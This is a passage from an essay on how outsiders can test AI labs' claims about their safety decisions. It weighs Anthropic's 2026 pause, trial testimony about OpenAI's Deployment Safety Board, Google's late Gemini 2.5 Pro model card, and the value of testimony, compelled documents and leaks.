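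Anthropic also had something to gain. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had listed its shares on 19 November, after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters that day, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. Investors evidently didn't see the holds as a disaster, but the rise doesn't prove that the holds cost Anthropic nothing, because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had spread over the same weekend.

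Anthropic's staffing changes are harder to explain as publicity. Amodei wrote that the company had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from teams that build and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic does less research each week as a result, and journalists can ask the staff whether their jobs changed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. For example, a pause made at a government's private request could look just like a voluntary one.

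The end of the release pause should help show whether Anthropic paused for the reason it gave. Amodei said the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require, so Anthropic must have some standard in mind. Outsiders should ask what it is, when Anthropic wrote it down, and how the classifiers scored before and after the pause. If Anthropic resumes releases with classifiers that are no better, it probably paused for another reason.

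### The Deployment Safety Board dispute

Outsiders can sometimes test a lab's account against evidence the lab didn't choose. The Musk v. Altman trial in spring 2026 produced such evidence about the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI-Microsoft body that reviewed models before release.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Sam Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the board. She answered "No" when asked whether Altman was telling the truth, as Peters reported in *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied about AI safety*. According to Tokenfeed, a news site, she then contacted Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and made sure the model went through the board anyway. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI board member, testified that Altman had been dishonest in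 this way about GPT-4 Turbo, so she and Murati were probably describing the same model.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local newspaper. Murati testified that she made sure the review took place, which contradicts Molo's claim if she was talking about the same model. Molo asked an expert witness, David Schizer, whether a board could accept such conduct. Schizer said it could not, but he was assuming that Molo's facts were true, so his answer is not evidence that they were.

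Musk's motives for suing OpenAI don't make Murati's account false. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's company xAI, Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. Musk did stand to gain, since winning could have hindered a rival's commercial ambitions, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* notes. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, OpenAI's lawyers also got former employee Rosie Campbell to agree that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's, but a lab can be more careful than xAI and still skip a review. Murati's own interests deserve some weight, since she briefly replaced Altman as CEO in 2023 and later founded a competing company.

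Murati's account is fairly credible because it is specific, she gave it under oath, and Kwon could contradict it. McCauley's account adds less if she learned of the episode from Murati. Three documents could settle most of the dispute: Altman's message to Murati (if he wrote one), Kwon's reply, and the Deployment Safety Board's record of the review. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, so a review dated 7 November, after the announcement, would be very different evidence from one dated in October.

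Even on Murati's account, the model got its review because one executive checked a claim she could easily have accepted, which reflects poorly on the process. An outsider reviewing other releases from that period should ask who, if anyone, made the same check.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish a safety report with every major new model, and it made similar promises to the G7 and at a summit in Seoul. On 2 April Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

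Google published the six-page card three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of a breach of trust, as Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. When Fortune asked in April whether the institute was involved, Google had not answered.

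A model card published after release doesn't show whether the tests came before or after the release. Google could have finished them in March and spent three weeks editing the six-page card, or it could have run them in April. Dated test logs would settle this, and a hash commitment in March would have let Google prove the date without publishing anything else. The lawmakers asked for something similar, including the exact testing timeline for each release.

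Late and missing documents were common in 2025, so each one is weaker evidence that a particular lab didn't deliberate. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks late, and published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier model. If 40% of labs that deliberate publish late, and 60% of labs that don't deliberate also publish late, a late system card lowers an observer's confidence that the lab deliberated only from 50% to 40%.

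Google first released the model as a "preview" and said in May that the detailed report would come with the final version. The public could already use the preview, so the lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible. Anthropic's undefined term caused much the same problem a year later. An outsider should find out which event a lab's promises are tied to before comparing them with the lab's dates.

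### Two accounts of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared misuse, so it released a partial version first and the full model months later. Critics suspected a publicity stunt, much as they did with Mythos Preview seven years later.

OpenAI and Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release of GPT-2 and later led the company's policy research, disagree about why OpenAI held the model back. In a 2025 post about its approach to safety, OpenAI presented the hold as an example of "outsized caution" and linked that caution to an old assumption that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Brundage accused the company of rewriting history and said that none of the caution depended on that assumption (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). In his view,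 releasing GPT-2 in stages and sharing lessons at each stage was fully consistent with OpenAI's current practice.

Both sides have a reason to prefer their version. OpenAI can justify faster releases more easily if its past caution was a mistake, and Brundage is defending a decision he helped make. The staged release fits Brundage's account well, since a company that only wanted to rehearse for a sudden leap could have withheld the model entirely. But outsiders can't fully infer OpenAI's reasons from what it did. A decision record from February 2019, with a public hash, would have let OpenAI and Brundage compare their memories with what people wrote at the time.

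### Testimony, documents and leaks

Outsiders learn about most of these disputes from sworn testimony, documents that a court forces a company to hand over, or employees who talk to journalists, and each of these sources has its own biases.

| Source | Why it helps | How it misleads | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn testimony | Lying is a crime, and the other side can ask questions | Memories fade, and witnesses may have grudges or rival businesses | Did the witness see this, or hear about it later? |
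| Compelled documents | People usually wrote them before they expected a lawsuit | Each side shows the pages that help it, and careful people avoid writing things down | What came just before and after this message? |
| Leaks | They can appear before the lab has settled on a story | Nobody can cross-examine an anonymous source, and unhappy staff may be likelier to talk | How many sources saw it themselves? |

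Documents that someone was compelled to hand over usually deserve the most weight. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that OpenAI's lawyer showed documents that contradicted Musk as he testified. Private messages can also be frank. Fortune (2026) reports that during Altman's brief removal in 2023, he texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied "Sam this is very bad". That message wasn't about releasing a model, but a similarly frank exchange from the week of a launch could show whether anyone still thought the launch could be stopped.

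Testimony can reveal things nobody wrote down, such as a conversation in a corridor, but its exact wording matters. The lawyer asked Murati whether Altman had told the truth "as you understand it", so her "No" establishes only what she believed. Lawyers also choose questions to win a case. Musk's side spent part of Altman's cross-examination using former colleagues' words to attack his credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). That may help jurors decide whom to believe, but an outsider learns little from it about any particular release.

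Leaks are the quickest of the three. On 24 November 2026, six days before Amodei's essay, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources on debates about whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public. This is decent evidence that people were raising objections before Anthropic announced its pause. Anthropic also told Mills that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model for security reasons, so it didn't invent the delay for the essay.

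Some of those sources may have heard about the debates from the same colleague, and employees who think the process works well have less reason to call a journalist. Mills also reports that staff fear executives will choose profit over safety, but that doesn't show what the executives decided.

A leak is much stronger evidence when the company confirms it against its own interest. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had. TechCrunch describes the India deployment as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to remove Altman in 2023.

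Lawsuits are slow and rare. Murati's testimony became public about two and a half years after GPT-4 Turbo's release, and only because a billionaire sued. An outsider judging a release now can ask the lab to preserve the messages from the weeks around the decision, including those on staff phones, and to let an attester read them, since a lab that has told the truth loses little by agreeing.
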